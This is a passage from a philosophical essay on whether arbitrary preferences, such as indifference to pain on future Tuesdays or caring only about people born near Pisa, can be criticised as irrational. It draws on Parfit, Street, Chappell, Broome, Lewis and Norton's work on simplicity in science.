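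The steady man's preferences are like this. On Sunday he prefers a severe pain in two days to a mild pain in three days, because the severe pain will fall on a Tuesday. If both pains come a day later, he prefers the mild one, so his preferences are not stationary. If someone offers him a severe pain in two days or a mild one in three on Monday instead, he also prefers the mild one, so his preferences are not time-invariant either. But he never changes his mind about whether he prefers a severe pain on a particular Tuesday or a mild one the next day.

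Failing these two conditions is not always a fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes someone who gives less weight to later rewards because they may become unavailable before she can collect them. She believes that the risk is the same every day but does not know how large it is. The longer she waits without losing the reward, the smaller she thinks the risk is. With suitable starting beliefs, she gives a reward *n* days away a 1/(1 + 0.2*n*) chance of surviving, which equals its hyperbolic weight in the table.

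On day 0 she therefore prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. If both are still available on day 30, she thinks the chance of losing the $110 overnight is only 1 in 36, so she values it at $106.94 and sticks to her choice. The hyperbolic discounter in the table starts again each day with the original weights, without adjusting them for the thirty safe days, and so he changes his mind.

On day 0, she would have chosen $100 at once over $110 the next day. By day 30, she would rather wait for the $110. Her preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant, but she has a good reason to choose differently, since she has learned something about the risk.

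The steady Tuesday man learned nothing between Sunday and Monday that could explain why his answers differ. They differ only because he cares about some dates and not others. A critic who thinks this is a poor reason is objecting that the date should not matter to him. Parfit made the same objection, and the critic cannot support it by pointing out that the man's preferences vary with the date.

### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

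Sharon Street defended a version of the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguished two ways of understanding the example.

On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight, so his earlier and later stages in effect have conflicting aims. The earlier stages arrange for the Tuesday stage to suffer so that the stages they care about more can avoid a lesser pain. The Tuesday stage then tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday. Readers may therefore object to the plan because it imposes agony on someone against his will, which is a moral objection rather than an objection to irrational preferences.

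On Street's other reading, the man's preferences stay the same all week. She calls this agent Indy and imagines that he has an unusual evolutionary history. His psychology follows a regular cycle, and he feels detached from any pain on certain days, which happen to be Tuesdays. Chappell compares him with a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy feels the pain on Tuesday but is calm about it before, during and after. Street argues that once readers imagine him in this much detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

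The evolutionary history matters because Street thinks natural selection has strongly influenced what people care about, such as their own survival and their children's. If people had evolved to live more like social insects, they might have cared much more about the community than about their own lives. Street does not think such creatures would be mistaken. In her view, people's reasons depend on the values they happen to have, and people are mistaken when their judgments do not fit with the rest of those values.

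The philosopher Julia Driver discusses this view in a chapter of *Reading Parfit* (2017), edited by Simon Kirchin. She quotes Street's claim that reasons depend on an agent's "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". On this view, someone who had started life with entirely different values would have had entirely different reasons. This is the "contingency of what matters" in the subtitle of Street's 2009 paper, which also mentions "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly.

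Indy is a fairly harmless eccentric. Driver considers a much nastier one, a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to harm other people. Parfit would say that Caligula has no reason to harm them. Driver points out that Street cannot say this, because harming people fits with everything else Caligula values.

Street also thought that Parfit's account of pain came close to her position. His account suggests that pain is bad only if people dislike it. If so, a sensation that nobody minded would apparently not be bad. Indy would then have nothing bad to avoid on Tuesdays, and Parfit could not accuse him of ignoring agony.

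### Chappell's experience-machine test

Chappell agrees with Street that a change of preferences at midnight complicates the example, and that it is better to imagine someone whose preferences stay the same. But he thinks Indy is the wrong person to imagine, because Indy does not suffer on Tuesdays in the ordinary way. Indy may simply prefer to have his pains on days when they will not make him suffer, which is no stranger than booking an operation for a day when the anaesthetist is at work.

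Chappell supports this by imagining Indy locked in a dungeon with no way to tell what day it is. One day Indy notices that he no longer minds pain, and works out that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes before any belief about what day it is, so it cannot be a response to the day. Parfit's man, by contrast, is indifferent to the pain because he believes it will fall on a Tuesday.

Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, which he calls the "pure" version. This man has the same psychology every day of the week, and his preferences refer explicitly to Tuesdays. If he wrongly believes it is Wednesday, pain feels as agonizing to him as on any other day.

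To find out whether someone is really like this, Chappell offers him two options involving an experience machine, an imaginary device that can give a person any experience:

1. On Tuesday, the machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering. It may make him believe that it is Wednesday, or prevent him in some other way from detaching himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

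Chappell thinks that either choice is a problem for Street. If Indy chooses moderate suffering on Wednesday, his choice is sensible, but he is not truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. A man who is truly indifferent to it will choose intense suffering on Tuesday, but if Indy does this, he no longer seems reasonable. He seemed reasonable before only because he had never had to suffer on a Tuesday.

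### What Street could answer

Street could let Indy choose Wednesday. She could say that readers who try to picture a man with steady preferences will picture someone like Indy, and that they should not trust their reactions to a man they cannot picture clearly. One reader of Chappell's post, who had a related worry, agreed that the pure version seemed irrational but admitted to filling in details that the story leaves open and that careful thought might rule out. Still, this answer would concede a good deal to Chappell, because choosing Wednesday shows that Indy cares about suffering on every day of the week. Street would then have defended a man with an unusual response to pain instead of a man with an arbitrary preference.

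She might also argue that Chappell has brought back the conflict he was trying to avoid. A man who believes it is Wednesday will desperately want the machine to stop, although he chose to be there. Chappell could reply that the man's values have not changed, and that he misapplies them because he has a false belief about the date. Similarly, a vegetarian who enjoys a sausage because someone told her it was meatless has not changed her mind about eating meat.

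That reply works less well if the man knows that it is Tuesday and the machine only prevents him from detaching himself. He must then find the pain as awful as anyone would but not care that he is having it. Chappell could explain this by distinguishing between disliking a sensation and caring whether one has sensations one dislikes. Parfit relied on much the same distinction when he exempted bodily dislikes from criticism but not preferences about which pains to have. The man could then hate every moment in the machine and still not object to having chosen it. This seems possible, though it is hard to imagine what the experience would be like for him.

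The answer that best fits Street's general view is that a steady man could choose intense suffering on Tuesday and would be another ideally coherent eccentric. Most people would find his choice horrifying because they care about suffering whenever it occurs, and Street could say that they have this concern because of evolution. The man lacks it, and nothing in his own values counts against his choice. Chappell would still find him irrational, but he relies on intuition and does not claim that the man's preferences are contradictory.

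Chappell's intuition may well be correct. Many readers will share it even after they understand that the man never changes his mind, has no circular preferences, and cannot lose money by trading back and forth. But if he is irrational, the explanation must be something other than inconsistency. Parfit thought the man was irrational because he ignores a strong reason to avoid agony. Someone who thinks the arbitrary line is itself a fault needs to explain why reason forbids it, since a person can draw such a line and remain consistent.

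## Can consistency be tested without ruling out some distinctions?

The man who steadily ignores pain on Tuesdays passes the usual tests of consistency. But anyone who applies those tests must first decide when two outcomes count as the same. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that requiring consistency rules out nothing unless reason also forbids people to care about certain differences. If he is right, a follower of Hume who criticises only inconsistent preferences already needs the kind of claim Parfit made about Tuesdays.

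Broome distinguished two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational on its own, but thinks that some combinations are. One of her requirements is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

### Maurice's holiday

Broome describes a man called Maurice, who chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. He chooses a holiday at home over Rome because cities bore him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, since he sees that choice as cultured.

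If H, R and M stand for home, Rome and mountaineering, and ≻ means "is preferred to", his preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. They form a cycle, so they are not transitive.

The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that they allow a money pump, as Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose Maurice plans to stay at home. A travel agent charges him £20 to go mountaineering instead, another £20 to switch from the mountains to Rome, and £20 more to cancel Rome and stay at home. He is back to his original plan but £60 poorer. If he had foreseen all three offers, he could have refused the first, but Gustafsson argues that other series of offers exploit even people who look ahead.

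Maurice can reply that H stands for two different things. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome (Hᵣ) is restful, while staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering (Hₘ) is cowardly. His preferences are really Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ, which is an ordinary ranking with a top and a bottom.

Maurice can say something similar about the £60. A money pump shows someone to be foolish only if he pays for something he could have kept for free. Maurice began with a cowardly holiday at home and ended with one that was not cowardly, because the last thing he turned down was Rome. He may think that change worth £60. If the agent rings again to offer him the mountains, he will have to pay again, but he could reasonably blame her for ringing. So the money pump cannot settle whether the two holidays at home are the same outcome, because calling him foolish already assumes that they are.

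People often defend themselves this way, and they are often right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) recounts the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest who may take one of two pieces of fruit and must leave the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple but, when offered the two apples, politely takes the small one. These choices also form a cycle, but only if taking the big apple is the same act whether or not it leaves the host with a smaller apple.

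### Why the defence works for everyone

But less sensible people can say the same thing. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Few people would trust his judgment as an investor. Yet his cycle disappears, as Maurice's did, if he ranks "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" at the top and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom.

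Any cycle will disappear if the outcomes are described in enough detail. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, since the B that loses to A has to be the same B that beats C. Suppose the description of every outcome includes what the alternative was. Then the first B is "B when the alternative was A" and the second is "B when the alternative was C", so the person's choices between different pairs never share an outcome. The person could choose between any number of pairs, in any way, without violating transitivity.

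### Broome's remedy

Broome concluded that reason must limit which differences count, and he described two ways to do so. The first is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a "justifier". The second is a rational requirement of indifference, under which people may describe outcomes in as much detail as they like but must rank two outcomes equally if no difference between them could make a preference rational. He thought the two rules were essentially equivalent.

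Suppose that the other options on offer are not a justifier in Herb's case. Under the first rule, Fiat is then a single outcome, and Herb's preferences are cyclic again. Under the second, there are two Fiat outcomes that he must rank equally, but he has put one first and the other last. Either way, his preferences violate transitivity. Maurice avoids this problem if it really is cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay at home, because the cowardice makes that holiday worse.

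According to Broome, a moderate Humean cannot accept either rule, because both imply that preferring one of the two Fiat outcomes to the other is irrational, whatever else Herb prefers. But if she rejects them, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of preferences that people could act on, and she might as well be an extreme Humean. Broome concluded, in a line Mamou quotes, that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

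It is harder to say which differences are justifiers. Broome held that a difference counts if it changes how good the outcome is. To test this, Filipović changes Maurice's reason for preferring the mountains to home. If this second Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching it after turning down the real thing. Filipović argues that we can't tell whether feeling silly makes the holiday worse in the relevant way unless we already know whether Maurice can rationally distinguish the two holidays at home. And if feeling silly counts, Herb can ask why his hatred of one of the Fiat purchases does not.

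Broome could accept some hard cases, since his argument requires only that some differences do not count. Filipović prefers to leave the outcomes as they were and accept that transitivity does not apply to every kind of choice. Maurice could then have a real cycle of preferences and still be rational. But it is then difficult to say which choices transitivity does apply to, and people who disagree about Herb may well disagree about that too.

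### Pain on Tuesday and pain on Wednesday

A critic who accepts Broome's requirement of indifference could use it against the steady Tuesday man:

1. He prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday.
2. He prefers mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday.
3. So, if his preferences are transitive, he prefers agony on Tuesday to agony on Wednesday.
4. The day of the week cannot make it rational to prefer one of two equal agonies to the other.
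5. So reason requires him to be indifferent between the two agonies, and he cannot meet that requirement while keeping his first two preferences and remaining transitive.

The fourth step is Parfit's claim that the date is no reason for the preference. Broome's argument does not establish this claim, because the ban on cycles can constrain preferences without it. A Humean who wanted to give up as little as possible might bar only distinctions based on what else was on offer. Herb would then count as inconsistent, but the Tuesday man would not. This rule is too crude as it stands, because the polite guest would also count as inconsistent, but it shows that transitivity can constrain preferences without a rule about dates.

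Distinctions between dates also interfere less with testing transitivity. If Maurice makes his three choices on three different weekends, he could claim that home in May and home in June are different outcomes. But a critic can ask him about all three pairs for the same weekend, so that he can't use the date to explain away a cycle in his preferences.

If Broome is right, though, the Tuesday man's defenders cannot reject a rule against caring about the day of the week merely because it forbids a preference that conflicts with nothing else the man wants. Their own demand for consistency depends on some rule of that kind.

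### Letting people's own concerns decide

James Dreier, who thought the Humean view "has very strong attractions", tried to do without such a rule in *Rational preference* (1996). He proposed that Maurice's own concerns should settle which outcomes differ. If Maurice prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about turning down the mountains for home in particular, his preferences don't really form a cycle, and nobody has to decide whether he is right to worry about cowardice. If he hasn't noticed that his preferences go round in a circle, or has noticed and doesn't care, he is irrational.

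Dreier's test uses a choice that nobody could face, between mountaineering and staying at home as it would be if Rome were the alternative (Hᵣ). Maurice claims to rank Hᵣ above Rome, and he ranks Rome above mountaineering, so he should prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering. If he says he would still rather go mountaineering, treating home as two different options has not cleared him of the charge of inconsistency.

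Some people would fail a test of this kind. Gustafsson describes someone who cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. In each of those pairs she prefers the cup with less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and because she has a sweet tooth, she prefers three. If she cares about sweetness and how much sugar she eats, but not about which other cup was on the tray, then mentioning the other cup adds nothing that matters to her, and her preferences do form a cycle. This approach fits Gustafsson's definition of a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about.

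On Dreier's view, then, transitivity still forbids certain combinations of choices and concerns, though it forbids no series of choices on its own. Herb, as Filipović describes him, cares only about his return, so he is inconsistent. Another investor would be consistent if he made the same choices because he cared about the pairings for their own sake, and would give up money to avoid buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. Broome would probably think this counts too many people as consistent, but a Humean could accept it, since to her this investor is no more irrational than someone who wants a saucer of mud.

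Mamou objects that Dreier's imaginary choice can give the wrong result. Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves Rome. But she prefers home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She seems rational. Yet if she imagines choosing between skiing and home as it would be if Rome were the alternative, she would still choose skiing, so she fails the test that Maurice passes.

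In Mauricette's case, the test seems to be applied to the wrong holiday. For her, Rome comes in two versions, one with homesickness and one without. If she compared home with Rome as it is when the alternative is skiing, she should choose Rome, and her explanation would hold up. Mamou anticipates a repair like this and thinks it demands too much, because people would have to rank a great many impossible options before anyone could call them rational. Ranking them all would certainly be tiresome, but people can have consistent concerns without having checked them all, and the Humean mainly needs there to be a fact about what Mauricette cares about.

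The steady Tuesday man easily meets this standard. He really cares which day a pain falls on, and he would give the same answers about any imaginary pair of pains.

### Finding the right description

Another Humean reply is that deciding which outcomes differ is part of understanding a person, and comes before judging whether the person is rational. Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, held that people want outcomes because of the properties those outcomes have. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema but knows that it will disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. The outing has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. Pettit thought that decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice, leaves out the role of these properties, and so depends on everyday psychology to determine when two outcomes are the same.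 Everyday psychology makes it easy to believe that Maurice is afraid of being a coward, but most people would want much more evidence before believing that Herb cares about the pairing of Fiat with Volkswagen.

Mamou finds Pettit's appeal to everyday psychology unconvincing, but agrees that decision theory alone cannot settle the question, because it begins with a description that is supposed to include everything the person cares about. Mamou's example is an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the options were 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. The two pairs of options are the same if people care only about how many live and die. The usual verdict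 of inconsistency therefore assumes that they do not also care about the difference between being saved and not dying.

Maurice likewise has to choose between his descriptions. His preferences are inconsistent if home, Rome and mountaineering cover everything he cares about, but consistent if he needs to distinguish two kinds of home. He cannot claim that both descriptions are right, and on Mamou's view moderate Humeanism does not settle which one is. Mamou concedes that someone could still argue that reason limits which descriptions people may use. To answer that argument, a Humean needs a way of choosing between descriptions that does not depend on which concerns are reasonable.

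### Lewis and perverse interpretations

Some of what she needs comes from Lewis. He thought an interpreter should presume that people have ordinary desires, even though perverse desires can fit a person's behaviour just as well. They can fit because a mistake about the person's beliefs can cancel out a mistake about their desires.

In Lewis's simplified picture, an interpretation of a person assigns a probability and a value to each way the world might be, and the person does whatever has the highest expected value. Suppose a woman has exactly the same evidence and behavior in two possible worlds, but people she will never meet live well in one and in misery in the other. The table gives two interpretations of her, with invented numbers.

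| Interpretation | Strangers live well | Strangers live in misery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value −10 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Perverse | probability 0.1, value −10 | probability 0.9, value 10 | −1 + 9 = 8 |

The perverse interpretation swaps the two pairs of numbers, which leaves the total unchanged, so both interpretations fit everything she does. But on the perverse one, she is nearly sure that the strangers are miserable and wants them to be. Lewis admitted that he had left a lot out, including the way basic values change, but he doubted that including it would remove the problem.

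Lewis applied his presumption in favour of natural beliefs and desires to an example of Saul Kripke's, in which "quaddition" matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain limit. Someone who has only ever worked with small numbers has done nothing to show that she is adding rather than quadding. Lewis thought she intends to add, because nothing suggests otherwise. But she could decide tomorrow to start quadding, to tease philosophers, and then an interpreter should believe her.

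The same presumption would let a Humean call Herb inconsistent without telling him what to care about. An interpreter who watches Herb go round in a circle can suppose either that he wants a higher return and is muddled about how to get it, or that he has a separate attitude to each pairing of companies. The second interpretation makes him consistent but gives him much more contrived desires. Without further evidence, the muddle is the more believable explanation, so the ban on cycles has some force even though the Humean has not called any single preference irrational.

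An objectivist might suspect that she has said so indirectly. Lewis wanted interpreters to ascribe attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life, and perhaps odd goals are unlikely only because they are unreasonable. But Lewis favoured natural contents for a different reason. He thought that if every property were equally fit to be the object of a thought, nobody's beliefs and desires would have any definite content. A less natural goal is harder to ascribe to someone, but it does not follow that anyone who has it is mistaken.

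If a stranger books a painful operation for a Tuesday, for example, most people will guess that the surgeon is better that day or that the patient misread the leaflet, rather than conclude that he does not care about pain on Tuesdays. But if he does the same with every doctor and dentist, refuses free changes of date, and always explains that he doesn't mind because it will be a Tuesday, then eventually the best explanation is that he really is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. An interpreter who accepts this has found out what he wants, and could still agree with either Parfit or Hume about whether it is irrational to want it.

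## Is an arbitrary goal like an ad hoc scientific theory?

Scientists will reject a theory that is internally consistent and fits every observation if it contains a pointless exception. Some critics of the Humean view think final goals can be criticized for the same reason.

They give the example of someone who values only the lives of people born within five miles of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Call her Clara. She values these lives for their own sake, not because of anything she believes about Pisa. Suppose two brothers need the same operation. The elder was born four miles from the tower and the younger six miles from it. Clara would sell her car to pay the elder brother's surgeon, but would not lend the younger one her phone to call an ambulance.

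Birthplaces never change, so Clara can be as consistent as the man who ignores pain on every Tuesday. The critics accept this, and argue from a comparison with science instead:

1. When two theories are otherwise equally good, it is rational to adopt the simpler one.
2. There is no good reason for this rule to apply to theories but not to final goals.
3. So a final goal that contains an arbitrary, ad hoc distinction is irrational.

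A Humean might reply that she has no objection to arbitrary goals. But to answer the second step, she has to explain why goals differ from theories, and for that she needs to know what is wrong with an arbitrary exception in a theory.

Some transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend life and health, make a similar appeal to simplicity. Almost everyone agrees that it is good to pull a six-year-old off a railway line and to cure a sick 45-year-old. These transhumanists argue that the same rule, that life and health are good, also covers a 95-year-old on the line and a 120-year-old who is starting to feel ill. People who think life stops being good at some age must add that age to the rule, which takes more information to state.

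One complaint about the rule "life is good until 80" is that nobody can explain why life should stop being good on that birthday. Another is that mentioning the birthday makes the rule longer. An even longer rule could answer the first complaint. For example, someone might say that life is good for as long as a person can enjoy company, follow a story or look forward to a meal, and explain why each of these matters. Few people would think this rule was worse, so they probably object to the birthday because it is unexplained rather than because it adds length.

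### An exception that nobody has tested

A theory is empirically adequate if it fits everything people have observed. John Norton explains in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that rival theories can both be empirically adequate, or close to it. In the sixteenth century, some astronomers followed Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the heavens, and others followed Copernicus, who put the sun there. Copernicus predicted the planets' positions slightly better, but Norton thinks Ptolemy's followers could have matched his accuracy by tinkering with their system.

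Ptolemy's followers could not explain why the planets appear to wobble in step with one another, so they had to treat it as a coincidence. Copernicus could explain it as an effect of watching the planets from a moving earth.

Norton also discusses theories that people contrive to match the evidence, which he says gain no support from matching it. Joining a tested claim to an unrelated one is another way to get a match too easily. If an astronomer's claim is true, the combined hypothesis "the astronomer is right and house prices will fall" has made a correct prediction, but this is no reason to expect house prices to fall.

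A theory could include an exception near Pisa in much the same way. Suppose forty laboratories, none of them near Pisa, heat a new alloy and find that it always expands by the same amount for each degree. Anna, a physicist, concludes that the alloy expands like this everywhere. Her colleague Bruno concludes that it does so everywhere except within five miles of the Leaning Tower, where it shrinks.

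Both theories fit all forty results, and Bruno has no evidence for the part about Pisa. But Anna hasn't tested the alloy in Pisa either, so the results alone cannot show that her theory is better.

### Twenty extra bits

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes this clearer. In the form that compares two theories, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence on Anna's theory ÷ probability of the evidence on Bruno's)

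Both theories give the forty results the same probability, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If Anna's theory is more probable now, it must have been more probable before anyone heated the alloy.

One way to set the starting odds is to halve a theory's starting probability for each extra bit it takes to state. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If Bruno's exception takes 20 extra bits, the starting odds against his theory are 2²⁰ to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1.

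Bruno could use 20 bits by choosing one of 1,024 towns (10 bits), one of 32 distances from the centre (5 bits) and one of 32 things for the alloy to do there (5 bits). This way of counting also suggests a reason for the penalty. Bruno has no more evidence that the alloy shrinks near Pisa than that it melts near Bruges, or for any of the million or so other possible exceptions, so they must equally share whatever probability he gives to there being an exception at all. Even if he is 90% sure that there is exactly one, Anna's theory gets the remaining 10%, which makes it about 117,000 times as probable as the exception near Pisa.

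Evidence could still make Bruno's theory more probable than Anna's. Suppose a test near Pisa is nearly certain to show the alloy shrinking if his theory is true, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing it if hers is, because the equipment might fail. Each independent test that showed shrinkage would then multiply the odds in Bruno's favour by about 1,000. If the odds against him started at a million to one, two such results would make the theories about equally probable, and a third would make his about 950 times as probable as hers.

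The same arithmetic applies to a friend trying to work out what Clara wants. He would be foolish to guess straight away that she cares about a circle around Pisa. But suppose his alternative explanation is that she helps about half the people who need it, at random. Each time she helps someone from the circle or refuses someone from outside it, the odds in favour of the circle double. Twenty such cases in a row would cancel the 20-bit penalty.

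Knowing what Clara wants does not settle whether she is mistaken to want it, just as with the man who books his operations for Tuesdays. The penalty counted against the friend's account of what she wants because that account was a guess. Clara's goal is not a guess, so the penalty does not apply to it.

### What would a goal be true of?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists simplicity as one standard for choosing between theories, alongside agreement with the data and with accepted background theories. People find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor*, this does not explain why simplicity should bear on whether a theory is true. Scientists might have better reasons to prefer simpler theories if those theories were more likely to be true, predicted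 new results better, or connected facts that otherwise looked unrelated.

Philosophers disagree about whether simpler theories are more likely to be true. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues against even the fairly weak claim that the more parsimonious of two theories is more probable when other things are equal. Parsimony usually means positing few things, or few kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from elegance, which roughly means having few and simple principles, and reports that philosophers have made more progress in justifying a preference for elegance than a preference for parsimony.

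Clara's critics need to appeal to elegance. Her goal contains an extra condition, but it values fewer people than a concern for everyone does. If the best goal were the one that valued the fewest things, total indifference would be the best goal.

The comparison with Bruno is strong if objectivism is true, because there are then facts about which lives are worth saving. Suppose Clara believes that only lives that began near Pisa are worth saving. The alternatives are that all lives are worth saving, or only those that began near Bruges, Toledo or some other town. Even if she were nearly certain that only lives that began near one town mattered, she would have no reason to think the town was Pisa. The argument that the possible exceptions must share their probability therefore counts against her belief as well as Bruno's theory.

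But Clara might agree that the younger brother's life is worth just as much as the elder's and still not care about it. To criticise her goal, an objectivist must add that people should want what they have reason to want, just as they should believe what the evidence supports. Chappell's comparison between desires and beliefs supplies this step. An objectivist can then fault Clara in much the same way as Anna can fault Bruno.

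A rule against unexplained exceptions would also give objectivists part of what Adams found missing in Parfit, a general way to recognise a bad goal. It would apply even to the goal of the man who cares only about strangers whose surnames have an even number of letters.

On the Humean view, goals are neither correct nor incorrect, because there are no facts for them to match. So although Clara could just as easily have wanted to save people from Bruges, that does not make her goal any less likely to be correct.

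The phrase "otherwise equally good" in the critics' first step creates another problem. In science, a simpler theory meets this condition only if it fits the data as well as its rival does. If the data about Clara are her own concerns, then the simple goal of saving everyone fits them badly, because she does not care about the younger brother. Giving up her goal for that one would be like choosing a simple theory that experiments have already refuted. Her case also differs from Bruno's, because nobody had tested the alloy in the place his claim was about, while Clara can confirm her indifference to people from elsewhere by noticing how she reacts to news about them.

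An objectivist would answer that the data should be judgments about what is worth caring about, not what Clara happens to care about. One such judgment is that the younger brother's death would be terrible. Her goal fits these judgments badly, however simple or complicated it is.

Even an objectivist cannot assume that science's reasons for preferring simplicity apply outside science. The philosopher Marc Lange reports that Michael Huemer and Elliott Sober both examined whether those reasons apply to philosophical theories and reached negative conclusions. Huemer concluded that in typical philosophical debates, positing fewer things is no evidence for a theory. Sober was more cautious, but found relatively few philosophical arguments from parsimony as good as the justified ones in science.

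Huemer's conclusion is about how many things a theory posits, so one could accept it and still object to Clara's extra condition. Other philosophers have also defended simplicity in philosophy against his argument. But in their second step, the critics put the burden on the Humean to say why goals differ from theories. If it is unclear whether the rule covers even philosophical theories, the critics need to do more to show that it covers goals.

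### Prediction and noise

Scientists have a clearer reason to prefer simple theories when their measurements contain random errors. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, Norton describes data scattered around a straight line. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. A curve with nine adjustable numbers can pass closer to the points, but only by bending to follow the errors, which statisticians call overfitting. The next measurement will have a different error, so the bends will probably make the prediction worse.

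McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, agrees that scientists have good reason to prefer simpler models when their data are noisy. But he argues that philosophers can't use the same reason, because their intuitions are usually unreliable because of systematic bias, which simplicity does not correct. For example, if the readings on a set of bathroom scales vary randomly by a kilo either way, a smooth line through a month of them will be close to the person's true weight. But if every reading is two kilos too high, the smooth line will also be two kilos too high.

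People's reactions do contain some noise. A man who looks back over a year of charity appeals may find that he ignored three in a row, all of which came on Mondays. He would be overfitting if he concluded that he didn't care about suffering he heard about on a Monday, since he was probably just tired. A preference for simple explanations can therefore help him find out what he cares about, whether or not Hume was right.

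Clara's indifference to people outside the circle is the same every day, so it is not noise. Perhaps her upbringing produced it. If so, and if there are facts about what matters that she could be wrong about, her indifference is more like the two-kilo error. Looking for a simpler rule would not necessarily correct it, because someone whose parents taught her to despise all foreigners may have a very simple pattern of concern.

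A goal also makes no predictions that could turn out to be false. An objectivist can test a theory about what matters by asking whether it gives the right verdict in new cases, but that again assumes that there are right verdicts. For a Humean, the closest thing to a failed prediction is inconvenience. Clara must check birth certificates before she knows whom to help, which she wouldn't have to do if she cared about everyone. But she may think her goal is well worth the trouble.

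### Connecting the moon and the stone

Isaac Newton argued that the force that keeps the moon in orbit is the same gravity that makes a stone fall. Norton points out that Newton assumed that the moon's matter would behave like ordinary matter if it were near the ground. This assumption rules out a separate celestial force, because if both that force and gravity pulled on the moon there, it would fall twice as fast as a stone. Simplicity also seems to support Newton, since he needed one force where an opponent might have needed two.

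Clara makes a similar assumption about people. She agrees that the younger brother's heart works like the elder's, and that he is just as afraid of dying. But she can care about only one of them without contradicting herself, because her concern is not part of how either brother works. She would contradict herself only if she also agreed that the brothers deserve the same concern, and then acted as if they did not. A Humean need not accept that there is any fact about what they deserve.

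A general concern for human life would connect Clara's many concerns for particular people, but her actual goal also connects them, and it explains why she does nothing for anyone else. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that reason pushes desires towards greater generality, but a Humean need not accept this just because scientists want general laws.

### Norton's birds

Norton also rejects the critics' first step, at least as a universal rule. He imagines a single line of bird footprints on a smooth beach, alternating left and right. Almost everyone would conclude that one bird had walked there, which is a simpler explanation than several one-legged birds hopping in perfect coordination. But if the beach were covered with tracks, most people would conclude that a flock had landed, even though one bird could have made them all.

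In both cases, people rely on what they know about birds. One-legged birds are rare, and flocks are common. Norton thinks that good appeals to simplicity in science always work like this. The word "simple" stands in for background facts that would take longer to state, and the facts differ so much from case to case that no general rule covers them all. He adds that nature often isn't simple. Alchemists tried to explain matter with three or four elements, but modern chemistry needs over ninety. Newton assigned the same cause to the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun, but the fire burns fuel and the sun shines by nuclear fusion.

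On this account, physicists' knowledge of metals counts against Bruno. An alloy's expansion depends on things like its composition and temperature, and a bell tower a few miles away affects neither. The million-to-one odds also depend on this kind of knowledge. The exceptions deserved equal shares of probability only because nobody knew of anything connecting the alloy with one town more than another.

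Scientists readily accept an odd-looking exception when they know its cause. A list of cities where a three-minute egg comes out runny might include La Paz, Lhasa and Quito but not Lima. The list would look arbitrary on a map, but every city on it is thousands of metres above sea level, where water boils at a lower temperature, and Lima is on the coast.

If Norton is right, the critics cannot take a general rule in favour of simplicity from science and apply it to Clara. They need background facts about what makes a life worth saving. An objectivist will say we have some. A life is worth saving because of what the person can enjoy, suffer, love and hope for, and being born six miles from a tower instead of four changes none of this. An objectivist who knows this can reject Clara's exception as confidently as Anna rejects Bruno's, but he could also use the same fact against Clara without mentioning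 simplicity.

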